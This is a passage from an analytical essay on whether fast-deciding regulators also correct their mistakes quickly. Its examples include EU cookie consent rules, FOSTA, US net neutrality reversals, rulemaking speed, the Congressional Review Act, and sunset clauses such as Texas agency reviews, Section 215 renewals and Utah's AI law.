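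The Commission tried again on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, which also proposed changes to the EU's AI Act. Under the proposal, websites could measure their own audiences without asking for consent. They would have to let people refuse with a single click, then wait six months before asking again. Browsers would eventually send each person's choice automatically, although media companies could ignore the signal. heise's *Data Retention* describes the wider plan to abolish the e-Privacy Directive and move parts of it into other laws. But Mildebrath and González Vidal still treated the directive as existing law in July 2026, nine and a half years after the Commission had called the directive's consent rule a failure.

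The delay is partly because people who agree that the banners have failed disagree about why. Many website owners think the law requires consent too often. Privacy campaigners blame sites that break the law with misleading designs and regulators who let them. They also worry that fewer banners will mean more hidden tracking. Evidence that people are tired of clicking fits both explanations.

### A law against sex trafficking

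Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which survived the 1997 ruling, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the 2010s, the classified-ads site Backpage relied on it to defeat claims by people whom traffickers had advertised there, some of them children. Congress responded with FOSTA, which passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. The law removed some of the immunity and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties for operators who recklessly disregard trafficking.

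FOSTA required a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought charges for the new crime once. No court had awarded a victim civil damages under the relevant section, and prosecutors had not sought restitution under it. Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such websites, but mostly under older racketeering and money laundering laws, which they already knew how to use.

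The side effects arrived much faster than the prosecutions. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. The GAO found that the market had split up and some sites had moved abroad, making it harder for police to gather tips and evidence. In a 2020 survey by the activist group Hacking//Hustling, 72% of 98 sex workers who worked online said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used the closed sites to screen clients or warn each other about dangerous ones. People who felt harmed were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may not apply to sex workers in general.

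FOSTA's effects are also difficult to separate from those of the FBI's seizure of Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before the law was signed. Critics take the seizure as proof that prosecutors never needed FOSTA. But it also means that some of the harm they attribute to the law came from the loss of Backpage.

Supporters reply that the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the law, because a law that scares websites into closing their sex ads will produce few cases to prosecute. The law did deter websites, as Craigslist shows, but it is less clear how long the effect lasted. A *Washington Post* fact-check in August 2018 found that the number of sex ads online had dropped sharply that April and then recovered much of the loss. Supporters also note that the GAO looked at only the first three years, and that the operator in the one prosecution later pleaded guilty.

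Congress learned from the review what had happened but changed nothing in response. A 2019 bill to study FOSTA's effects on sex workers' health and safety did not pass. In July 2023, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read its ban on promoting or facilitating prostitution narrowly, as covering roughly what the law already treats as aiding a crime. The ruling gave some protection to people who write about sex work or offer safety advice, but it could not reopen the websites that had closed five years earlier for fear of a broader reading.

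A sex worker who wants FOSTA repealed and a legislator who wants fewer sex ads can accept every number in the GAO's report and still disagree about whether the law was a mistake. But they should be able to agree on whether it helped trafficking victims, which was its stated purpose. On the evidence up to 2021, the law had done little for victims in court, and nobody had good data on whether trafficking had fallen.

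### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, and should not block a website, slow it down or charge it for a faster connection to customers. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has gone back and forth on it. The FCC has five members, and the president's party normally holds the majority. It adopted a first set of general rules in December 2010, and a court struck down the main ones in January 2014. Then the pace picked up:

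| Date | Decision | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2015 | Adopts stronger rules | FCC, 3–2 |
| 14 December 2017 | Repeals them | FCC, 3–2 |
| 25 April 2024 | Restores them | FCC, 3–2 |
| 2 January 2025 | Strikes them down | Federal appeals court |

The 2015 rules lasted less than three years, but their repeal looks more like a reversal than a correction. Democrats on the commission voted for the rules each time and Republicans voted against them. No outcome in the table depended on a member changing sides after seeing how the policy had worked.

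Supporters say the 2017 repeal was the mistake. Many Americans can choose from only one or two fast providers, so a customer whose provider slows down a rival's video service may have no other fast provider to switch to. Comcast had already interfered with file-sharing traffic in 2007, and AT&T had restricted FaceTime on some mobile plans in 2012. On this view, punishing abuses after they happen would come too late for a small company that never reached its customers.

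Opponents say the mistake was the 2015 decision, which placed internet providers under rules written for telephone monopolies. They argue that the threat of price regulation discouraged companies from building faster networks. When the FCC repealed the rules, it cited an estimate that investment by the largest providers had fallen by 5.6% between 2014 and 2016. Free Press, a group that supports net neutrality, found that publicly traded providers invested 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. The two figures cover different companies, years and types of spending. Neither shows what providers would have spent without the rules, and companies often plan networks years before an FCC vote.

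Research across countries gives the opponents some support. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues (2022) compared 32 wealthy countries and estimated that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by 22% to 25%. This large effect deserves more weight than either side's count of American spending. But governments choose when to adopt such rules, and often change other telecoms laws at the same time, so the study can't fully isolate the effect of net neutrality.

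Even the repeal did not settle whether the rules were needed. The worst predictions, that providers would block websites or sell access to them in packages, did not come true. Opponents conclude that the rules were unnecessary. Supporters answer that California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and that providers had good reason to behave while the courts or the next FCC might restore the rules. Fangfan Li and colleagues (2019) found, from tests run by phone owners, that American mobile carriers slowed video both before and after the federal rules ended in June 2018. So the repeal may have mattered less than either side expected, perhaps because companies don't redesign their networks around a rule they expect to change again.

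The appeals court ended the cycle in 2025 without deciding which policy was better. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear, so the appeals court interpreted the law itself and concluded that Congress had not given the FCC the power to impose these rules on internet providers. Courts had previously let the FCC choose either policy, which is why it could keep switching. The FCC will now probably need a new statute to restore the rules, even if good evidence emerges that the repeal was a mistake.

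## Do bodies that decide quickly also correct themselves quickly?

A regulator that can make a rule in weeks should, in principle, be able to drop it in weeks. Eight of the best-documented drug, financial and internet cases give this idea only partial support. They appear here in order of the time from formal proposal (or application) to adoption:

| Decision | Time to adopt | Time to correct | Who corrected it |
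|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use of hydroxychloroquine (US) | Weeks | 79 days | FDA |
| Stock market circuit breaker (China) | 3 months | 35 days | CSRC |
| Audit standard for internal controls (US) | 5 months | 3 years 8 months | The board that wrote it |
| Data Retention Directive (EU) | 6 months | 8 years 1 month | CJEU |
| Approval of Makena (US) | 7 months | 12 years 2 months | FDA |
| Privacy Shield (EU) | 9 months | 4 years | CJEU |
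| Indecency provisions (US) | 1 year | 1 year 4 months | US Supreme Court |
| Cookie consent rule (EU) | 2 years | More than 16 years so far | Nobody by July 2026 |

The two fastest decisions were also corrected the fastest, and the slowest has yet to be corrected. The decisions in between show little pattern. The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in about half the time Congress spent on the indecency provisions, but the directive then stood six times as long as those provisions did.

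These cases are hand-picked, and another selection could easily give a different order. Some of the dates are also debatable. Makena's seven months cover only the successful application. Counting from its maker's first application in 2006 would make the adoption time almost five years.

Courts made three of the seven corrections, so in those cases the body that decided did not correct itself at all.

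### The same procedure in both directions

The main reason to expect bodies that decide quickly to correct themselves quickly is that they usually repeal a rule by the same procedure they used to make it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American federal agency making a rule publishes a proposal, lets the public comment, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the significant comments (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). To repeal the rule, the agency must go through the same steps again (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2016). Making or repealing a rule this way usually takes at least a year, according to Government Executive (2026). By contrast, a minister who can ban a product by order can generally lift the ban by order too.

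American courts also require an agency to justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one. In 1977 the Department of Transportation decided that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. Its road safety agency rescinded the requirement in 1981, under a new president and before it took effect. The Supreme Court overturned the rescission in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), holding that the same standard applied and that the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

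*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. An agency needs good reasons for its new policy but does not have to prove that it is better than the old one. However, the agency must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy. Both conditions often apply to corrections. An agency that has discovered a mistake usually has to contradict its earlier findings, so it must explain more than an agency whose new leaders just have different priorities.

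The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a more general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who must consent before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the fewer changes they can all accept.

Suppose three parties must agree on how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They prefer 2, 5 and 8, and the rule is currently set at 6. Any change would be worse for at least one of them, so the rule stays at 6. Then new evidence convinces all three that the rule should be two points stricter than they had thought. They now prefer 4, 7 and 10, but the first party still finds 6 too strict and blocks any increase. On the same evidence, a single official who had preferred 6 would raise the rule to 8. The three parties would agree to tighten it only if the evidence moved them by more than four points. So a body with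 many veto players may correct its worst mistakes but leave moderate ones in place, even when all of them draw the same conclusion from the evidence.

The theory fits the cookie rule, which the European Commission called a failure in 2017 but could not replace without the Parliament and the national governments. It also helps explain why courts corrected so many of the mistakes in the table, since a court can end a law without the consent of the people who passed it.

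Drug approval is the most obvious exception to the pattern that bodies correct themselves about as quickly as they decide. The FDA took much longer to withdraw the drug Makena than to approve it, because by then a company had an approval to defend.

### Has American rulemaking become too slow?

If agencies must follow the same procedure to change a rule as to make one, an agency that takes too long to make rules will also take too long to fix them. Many American lawyers think this has happened, a view known as the ossification thesis. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts, Congress and the White House had imposed so many extra requirements since the 1970s that agencies struggled to issue or revise rules in a reasonable time.

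Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this by measuring the time from proposal to final rule for 2,718 rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. For proposals from 1950 to 1975, the department finished about 80% within 200 days and 90% within a year. For proposals from 1976 to 1990, it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%.

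Rulemaking had clearly slowed down, but the department completed almost nine in ten of its proposals in both periods and issued over 50% more rules a year in the second. Only 17 rules took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is fairly weak. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) mentions a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

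Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that Yackee and Yackee began measuring too late in the process. Agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal, because courts may reject a final rule that differs too much from it. A study of 90 EPA air pollution rules found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce calculates that if the Interior Department divided its time the same way, a rule that took two years from proposal to completion would have taken about seven in total.

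Pierce also argues that ossification affects only high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year across the government, and that the effect is hard to see in the Interior data because they include thousands of routine rules. This is a good objection, but it weakens his first one. If most of the department's rules were routine, it probably didn't spend years preparing each one, as the EPA did with its air pollution standards. Pierce acknowledges that nobody had measured the full process for a large sample of major rules, so the dispute over the rules that matter most remained open.

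*Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, is the study most relevant to error correction. It traces what happened to 183 finished rules from the EPA, the Federal Communications Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once and published 462 revisions in total.

Only a third of those revisions went through formal notice and comment. The law lets an agency skip that process for "good cause", when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Many of the revisions were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table heading, but some changed what a rule required. OSHA changed a "should" to a "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which turned advice into an obligation, and the EPA exempted a whole group of industries from a standard on cleaning solvents.

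So a body with a slow official procedure may have a quick unofficial one. But Wagner and colleagues also found that regulated companies prompted many of the changes, and they worry that well-organised groups get more attention than the general public. A company that can't comply with a rule will tell the agency straight away, while people who breathe slightly dirtier air because of an exemption may never find out. Informal revision is therefore likely to fix rules that are too strict faster than rules that are too lax.

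### Rules first, comments later

Emergency rules allow a closer comparison because the same agencies make them through a faster process. An agency with good cause can issue a binding interim final rule without proposing it first. It then normally asks for comments and promises to make any necessary changes in a later final rule. If quick decisions led to quick corrections, we would expect agencies to keep that promise.

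They often don't. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined 123 rules with large economic effects that agencies had issued without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. The agencies asked for comments on 77 of them:

| What the agency did next | Rules |
|---|---|
| Published a follow-up and changed the text | 31 |
| Published a follow-up without changing the text | 20 |
| Published no follow-up by June 2012 | 26 |

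When agencies followed up on a rule, they changed it about 60% of the time, most often because of the comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security took nearly two years to drop two requirements from a 2009 rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow. The 26 rules without a follow-up probably contained some mistakes too, unless agencies had chosen to follow up on the rules that needed work. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that the comments had informed later guidance, but the public never got a reply.

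*Interim Final Rules* (Bosch, 2020), written for the American Action Forum, a think tank that is generally critical of regulation, covers a longer period. It found that 61% of the significant interim final rules issued since November 1993 were still in place without a replacement. Some were only months old, so part of that figure reflects rules that agencies had not yet had time to replace. A rule may also persist because it works. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), from ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, also says that agencies often fail to publish the final rule, but it cites Bosch's count, so it isn't independent confirmation.

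Agencies now almost always request comments on major interim final rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 116 such rules from January 2013 to January 2025, many of them responses to COVID-19, and found requests for comments in 99%. These requests let people report mistakes but don't oblige anyone to fix them.

The courts have not settled what should happen when an agency skips the first round of comments without good cause. Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, found that some judges let later comments cure the problem and others did not. They propose that courts presume such a rule is invalid and require the agency to show, among other things, that it took the late comments seriously. But according to ACUS, the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that an interim final rule can satisfy the law even if the agency had no good cause to skip the proposal. That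 position makes it easier for agencies to act before taking comments, but does not make them reconsider their rules afterward.

### What slow procedures catch

Consultation takes time, but it gives outsiders a chance to find a mistake before it affects anyone. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), almost all of 52 government offices said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules, though officials have an interest in saying so. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-running dispute between scholars who think comments inform rules and those who think agencies have already made up their minds. The changes to interim rules suggest that comments have some effect, since the original text was already in force and anyone can see what the agency altered.

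If consultation works, it also distorts comparisons of correction time. Imagine two agencies that each draft ten bad rules. Six have obvious flaws that would come to light within a year, and four have subtle flaws that take six years to correct. The first agency adopts all ten immediately. Its average correction time is 3 years, and its mistakes stand for 30 years in total. The second agency consults, catches the six obvious mistakes and adopts only the four subtle ones. Its average correction time is 6 years, twice as long, but its mistakes stand for only 24 years in total. Judged by average correction time, the second agency looks worse because it never made the mistakes that were easiest to fix. (The example ignores the cost of delaying good rules during the consultation, which could easily outweigh those six years.)

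Consultation can also help people notice mistakes later. Popper's advice to compare results with expectations works only if somebody wrote the expectations down. In one final rule from 1959, the National Park Service said little more than that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". Yackee and Yackee found that the service's final rules averaged 849 words before 1976 and 4,014 afterwards, partly because it had begun to answer comments in detail. The longer rules give critics much more to check. People who commented on a rule are also more likely to know what it was supposed to do and to complain if it fails.

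Consultation can still miss the main problem. In response to consultation on China's circuit breaker, the CSRC shortened the trading halt but kept the narrow gap between the two thresholds, which was probably the more serious flaw.

A body that decides quickly can have trouble correcting itself for several reasons. It may not have collected enough evidence at the start to recognise a failure later. When the SEC banned short selling of nearly every large financial stock at once, for example, researchers had to construct their own comparison groups. A fast body may also make more decisions than its staff can monitor, and its officials may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that much of the agency's authority rests on its reputation for competence, which a withdrawn drug can damage. Deliberative bodies also have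 reputations to protect, but a body that acted alone cannot share the blame for a mistake.

A body that can easily change its rules may change them for reasons unrelated to evidence. The FCC adopted, repealed and restored net neutrality rules within a decade, each time by a party-line vote.

### Fast repeals that are hard to undo

Congress can quickly repeal an agency's rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which then has roughly 60 working days to reject one by a simple majority in each house, without the threat of a Senate filibuster. The president can veto the rejection. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so Congress mostly uses the act just after the White House changes party, against rules from the previous administration's final months. Between the start of President Trump's second term and mid-2026,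 he and Congress repealed 23 rules this way, all from the Biden administration, according to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026).

The first repeal under the act shows that repealing a rule can be much faster than making one. OSHA worked for about ten years on a standard to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive tasks, and issued it in November 2000. Congress and President George W. Bush repealed it four months later, before employers had to comply with most of it. Critics had serious objections to its cost, but nobody could yet have known how well it worked. Most rules that can be repealed under the act are also too new for anyone to know this. A repeal under the act is therefore usually a reversal, or at best a correction based on forecasts.

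The act also makes the repeal hard to reverse. An agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" as a rejected one unless Congress passes a law that specifically authorises it. The act doesn't define the phrase, so an agency has to guess how different a new rule must be. OSHA never issued another ergonomics standard.

The bar on reissuing a rejected rule is not absolute. In 2017 Congress rejected an SEC rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Another law still required the SEC to have a rule on the subject, so the agency adopted a less demanding version in 2020. But Congress can mistakenly repeal a useful rule in weeks, and restoring it may require a new statute.

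The Trump administration has also tried to get agencies to repeal rules faster. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes memoranda urging agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful without public comment. One encouraged agencies to rely on legal arguments instead of analyses of a rule's effects. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* found after a year of tracking that agencies had sometimes resisted skipping comment across the board. A repeal on purely legal grounds may be justified, since an agency shouldn't enforce a rule it had no power to make. But an unlawful rule can still work well, so these repeals are weak evidence that an agency has learned what works.

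### Deciding and detecting

The eight cases can't show whether fast-moving bodies generally correct themselves faster. The theory and the American evidence support a narrower claim, that a quick procedure can shorten the time between finding a mistake and ending it if the body can use the procedure for repeals and wants to. The unanswered comments on interim rules suggest that bodies often don't want to.

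A quick procedure speeds up detection much less, because detection depends mainly on how soon the harm shows and whether anybody is looking for it. Hydroxychloroquine and the circuit breaker were unusually favourable cases because the evidence came so quickly. Detection took 31 of the circuit breaker's 35 days, about 8 of Makena's 12 years, and seven and a half of the 8 years that Britain kept its mortgage affordability test. Instant repeal would not have shortened detection in any of these cases. With cookie banners, by contrast, more than half of the delay has come after detection, mostly from the need to agree on a replacement.

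## Do sunset clauses get bad rules corrected?

The EU kept its cookie rule for years after the Commission had called it a failure, because a rule normally stays in force until enough people agree to change it. A sunset clause reverses that default by ending the rule on a set date unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing legislation takes so much effort.

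The earlier example of three parties shows how expiry could help. They had come to prefer 4, 7 and 10 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, but the first party's veto kept the rule at 6. Suppose instead that the rule expires and strictness falls to 0 unless all three agree on a replacement. The first party would now accept any rule below 8, because it would be closer to 4 than 0 is. The three could then settle on 7.

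Expiry can end a good rule in the same way. If the first party wanted no rule, it could refuse every offer until the rule expired, however strongly the other two objected.

In 1789, the first US Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was pointless because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. That same year, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. James Madison replied that this would bring instability and factional fighting.

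### Rules, agencies and permissions

An expiry date can apply to a rule, an agency or a single permission. When a restriction expires, people can do what it prohibited, so expiry mainly guards against rules that are too strict. When a permission expires, as the EU's conditional drug authorisations do each year, the holder has to stop, so expiry guards against decisions that are too lenient. The effects of an agency expiring are harder to predict, because the laws it enforced may survive and another body may take them over.

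Many sunset clauses are meant to end temporary measures rather than correct mistakes. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) describe how COVID-19 laws used sunset clauses heavily, mainly to make sure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary. A lockdown power that lapses when the epidemic fades may have been the right rule while it was in force.

A sunrise clause, by contrast, delays a law's start until certain conditions are met. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, Frazier wants regulators to prove that they can enforce a law before it takes effect. He cites California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court postponed them. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás instead uses the term for clauses that set out safety measures in advance for a risky technology still in development.

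Frazier's version could prevent a law from taking effect before anyone is ready to enforce it. It could also leave people unprotected for years, and a legislature that disliked the law could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to pay for staff.

### Texas and the other states

In the 1970s many Americans thought state agencies were wasteful and almost impossible to close. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government, promoted sunset laws as the remedy. Under a typical sunset law, an agency would close on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. The first state passed one in 1976. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano counts 35 states that adopted them.

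Enthusiasm soon faded. Gersen reports that the reviews took agencies and committees a lot of time and seemed to bring few benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Romano is more positive, accepting that no major agency closed but saying that the reviews improved the way many agencies worked. More than 20 states still had some form of active review when she wrote in 2014. By her own account, though, the supporting studies are few and mostly qualitative, so they can't show how many of the improvements would have happened without a deadline.

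Texas has had a sunset process since 1977. A 12-member commission reviews more than 150 agencies, each about every 12 years, and most of them close automatically unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews up to 2025. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews, and another 54 whose work it moved or merged. These totals have grown slowly, from 38 and 46 in 2017, according to Mulverhill's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (2017).

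Abolition is a poor measure of success, however, because most agencies do something the state needs. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. After a review in 2018–19, Texas cut its types of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36 and modernised laws that had barely changed since 1935. This correction was substantial but slow. On a 12-year cycle, the alcohol agency should already have come up for review about three times.

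Even letting an agency lapse may change less than it seems to. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but a separate law moved the lottery to another department.

Because a sunset bill has to pass, people can also use it to press unrelated demands. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use sunset bills to make government bigger. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used a bill to keep the state's medical board open as leverage for unrelated measures, including limits on which toilets transgender people could use. Although nobody in the dispute claimed that Texas should stop licensing doctors, the regular session ended without the bill, and the governor had to call a special session.

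### Renewing surveillance powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators wide new powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and some short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Section 215, one of the two that remained temporary, let the government obtain business records with the approval of a secret court. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

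| When | What Congress did with Section 215 |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | Renewed it until the end of 2009, with some new safeguards |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Extended it four times without changing it |
| June 2015 | Let it lapse briefly, then renewed it but banned bulk collection |
| November 2019 | Extended it for three months |
| March 2020 | Let it lapse |

The four extensions were routine. The phone programme was secret, so the public could not object to it and many members of Congress did not know what they were renewing. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013. In January 2014, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. By 2015 legislators had this evidence and a deadline, and supporters of the programme had to accept limits to keep the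 rest of Section 215.

Detection took seven years from the court's first order for bulk collection in May 2006, the decision took another two, and unwinding took six months. The renewal dates did not speed up detection, because Congress voted repeatedly without the relevant facts, but they probably shortened the decision.

The text of a law doesn't always show whether its renewal was routine, because legislators who find that a rule works should renew it unchanged. A more useful test is whether they had evidence about how the rule had performed and might really have refused to renew it.

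Even a real review can leave the main dispute unresolved. Section 702, a separate power from 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 vote, but the renewal did add other limits on FBI searches.

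### Laws that did expire

A 1978 law let independent counsels investigate senior officials without the Justice Department's normal control. Congress set the law to expire after five years and renewed it several times. By the late 1990s, one counsel had investigated the Reagan administration over secret arms sales to Iran, and another, Kenneth Starr, had investigated President Clinton. Many people in both parties now thought these prosecutors had too few limits, and Starr himself testified against renewal. Congress let the law lapse in June 1999. This looks like a real correction, because people who shared the law's original aim had changed their minds about the law, but the correction took 21 years.

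The federal ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004 after ten years, is harder to classify. A study for the Justice Department that year concluded that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at best. But the ban had exempted weapons that people already owned, so ten years may have been too short to test it. Most legislators also had firm views on guns before any of the evidence was available.

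Sometimes a law lapses even though hardly anyone wants it to. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorist attacks. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired because the Senate did not hold a regular vote in time.

### The case for temporary laws

Gersen argues mainly that legislators know more about a law's effects after five years than when they passed it, so their second decision is more likely to be right, especially if they were very uncertain at first. He thinks temporary laws suit new and frightening risks particularly well. People often overestimate a danger that has just made the news, and politicians can rarely resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act now and reconsider once the fear has faded. Repeated votes may also make lobbyists more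 honest, because a lobbyist who misleads legislators will need their help again.

He adds that much of this advantage disappears if legislators examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. And if their first decision was right, the second vote takes time and gives the law's opponents another chance to end it.

Whether a sunset clause helps depends heavily on how well lawmakers decide which laws to renew. Suppose that 30 of a country's 100 laws are mistakes, and that each bad law does as much harm as each good one does good. If deadlock let a tenth of them lapse at random, the country would lose 3 bad laws and 7 good ones, and would be worse off. For expiry to help here, a bad law has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to lapse as a good one, which requires some sort of review.

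Romano proposes that financial laws passed during crises expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. She argues that Congress acts fastest when it knows least about what went wrong, and then rarely fixes the resulting laws. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the internal-control audits it had required after Enron. Romano and Levin add in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* that financial markets keep changing, so a law that never changes can stop working even if it worked well at first.

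The law professor John Coffee objects that the public pays attention only during a crisis, while banks lobby all the time, so a review held years later would favour the banks. He also thinks regulators soften the worst parts of crisis laws even without a deadline. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby all the time, and that banks would find it harder to dominate public hearings in Congress than technical work inside an agency. The internal-control audits give each some support. The accounting board rewrote its own standard in under four years, as Coffee would expect, but it did so partly under pressure from Congress.

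Another difficulty with Romano's proposal is that a review five or six years after a crisis will often fall in a calm period, when a rule against rare disasters has visible drawbacks but no visible benefits. Britain's mortgage test had this problem. If America's post-crisis bank rules had expired in 2015 or 2016, Congress would have had to decide whether to renew them long before the bank failures of 2023.

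Experimental laws, which also expire, can provide better evidence because they apply a rule to a limited group or area first. But *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) warns that governments often design these experiments badly, which makes it hard to tell whether the rule caused the results. The SEC's pilots on short selling and tick sizes avoided that problem by including control groups.

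### The costs of repeated renewal

Many temporary provisions in American tax law are called "extenders" because Congress usually extends them. The tax credit for business research began in 1981, and Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Each deadline gave companies a reason to lobby and politicians a chance to ask them for donations. Congress also let the credit lapse several times and usually restored it retroactively, which rewarded companies for research they had already done. This history fits Kysar's (2011) view that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

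Uncertainty about whether a rule will last can also make it less effective. If a factory expects a safety rule to end in two years, it may choose a cheap temporary fix over new equipment, or do nothing and wait for the rule to expire. The review then finds poor results partly caused by the expiry date. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams include duplicated switching costs among the drawbacks of temporary laws, since people may have to adapt to a rule and then adapt again when it expires.

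*Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for long-term certainty, because laws have to keep up with the society they govern. That is a reasonable defence of occasional review, but it would not reassure a company that has to ask Congress to renew the same tax credit every year or two.

### Expiry dates in AI law

Frazier wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them after an evaluation. His example of a rule that has gone out of date is the American requirement that truck drivers put out warning triangles when they stop on the road. A driverless truck can't do this, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along just to place them. When he wrote, regulators had not approved warning lights as an alternative.

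An expiry date might not have helped much with the triangle rule. If the rule had come up for renewal every ten years, regulators would have been right to renew it until driverless trucks appeared, and the next deadline could then have been years away. Frazier also concedes that legislators may promise a faithful review to win votes and that the evaluation may leave out critical information. He suggests that university centres for AI law could do the evaluations.

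Utah has already tried an expiry date, in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024. The amendments required people in licensed occupations to disclose when a client was dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to do so if a customer asked. They also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with a "learning laboratory" that could temporarily relax state rules for companies testing AI products.

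The act's repeal clause covered only the chapter on the office and its laboratory, and the duty to disclose AI had no end date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* incorrectly describes the whole act as due to expire in May 2025.

Legislators proposed an extension on 24 February 2025, and it became law on 25 March, five weeks before the deadline, according to *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The bill moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027 and changed nothing else. An initial agreement with the office could last 12 months, and the office was not yet 11 months old, so no full-length agreement could have finished and there was little to review.

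Legislators renewed the temporary part unchanged, but in the same session they narrowed the disclosure duty, which had no expiry date. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) requires licensed professionals to announce their use of AI only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health data or offer medical or legal advice. The bill that narrowed the duty also moved the repeal date, so the deadline may have helped bring the whole subject back onto the agenda.

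The next decision may be better informed, because the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) require the office to audit companies regularly and to tell legislators which agreements it has signed. But they also removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with the companies, which would have made the results easier to judge. An agreement can now last up to three years with extensions, while the repeal date remains 1 July 2027. A one-year agreement signed in autumn 2026 would outlast the chapter that authorised it, and the 2026 bill doesn't provide for that.

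### What makes an expiry date useful

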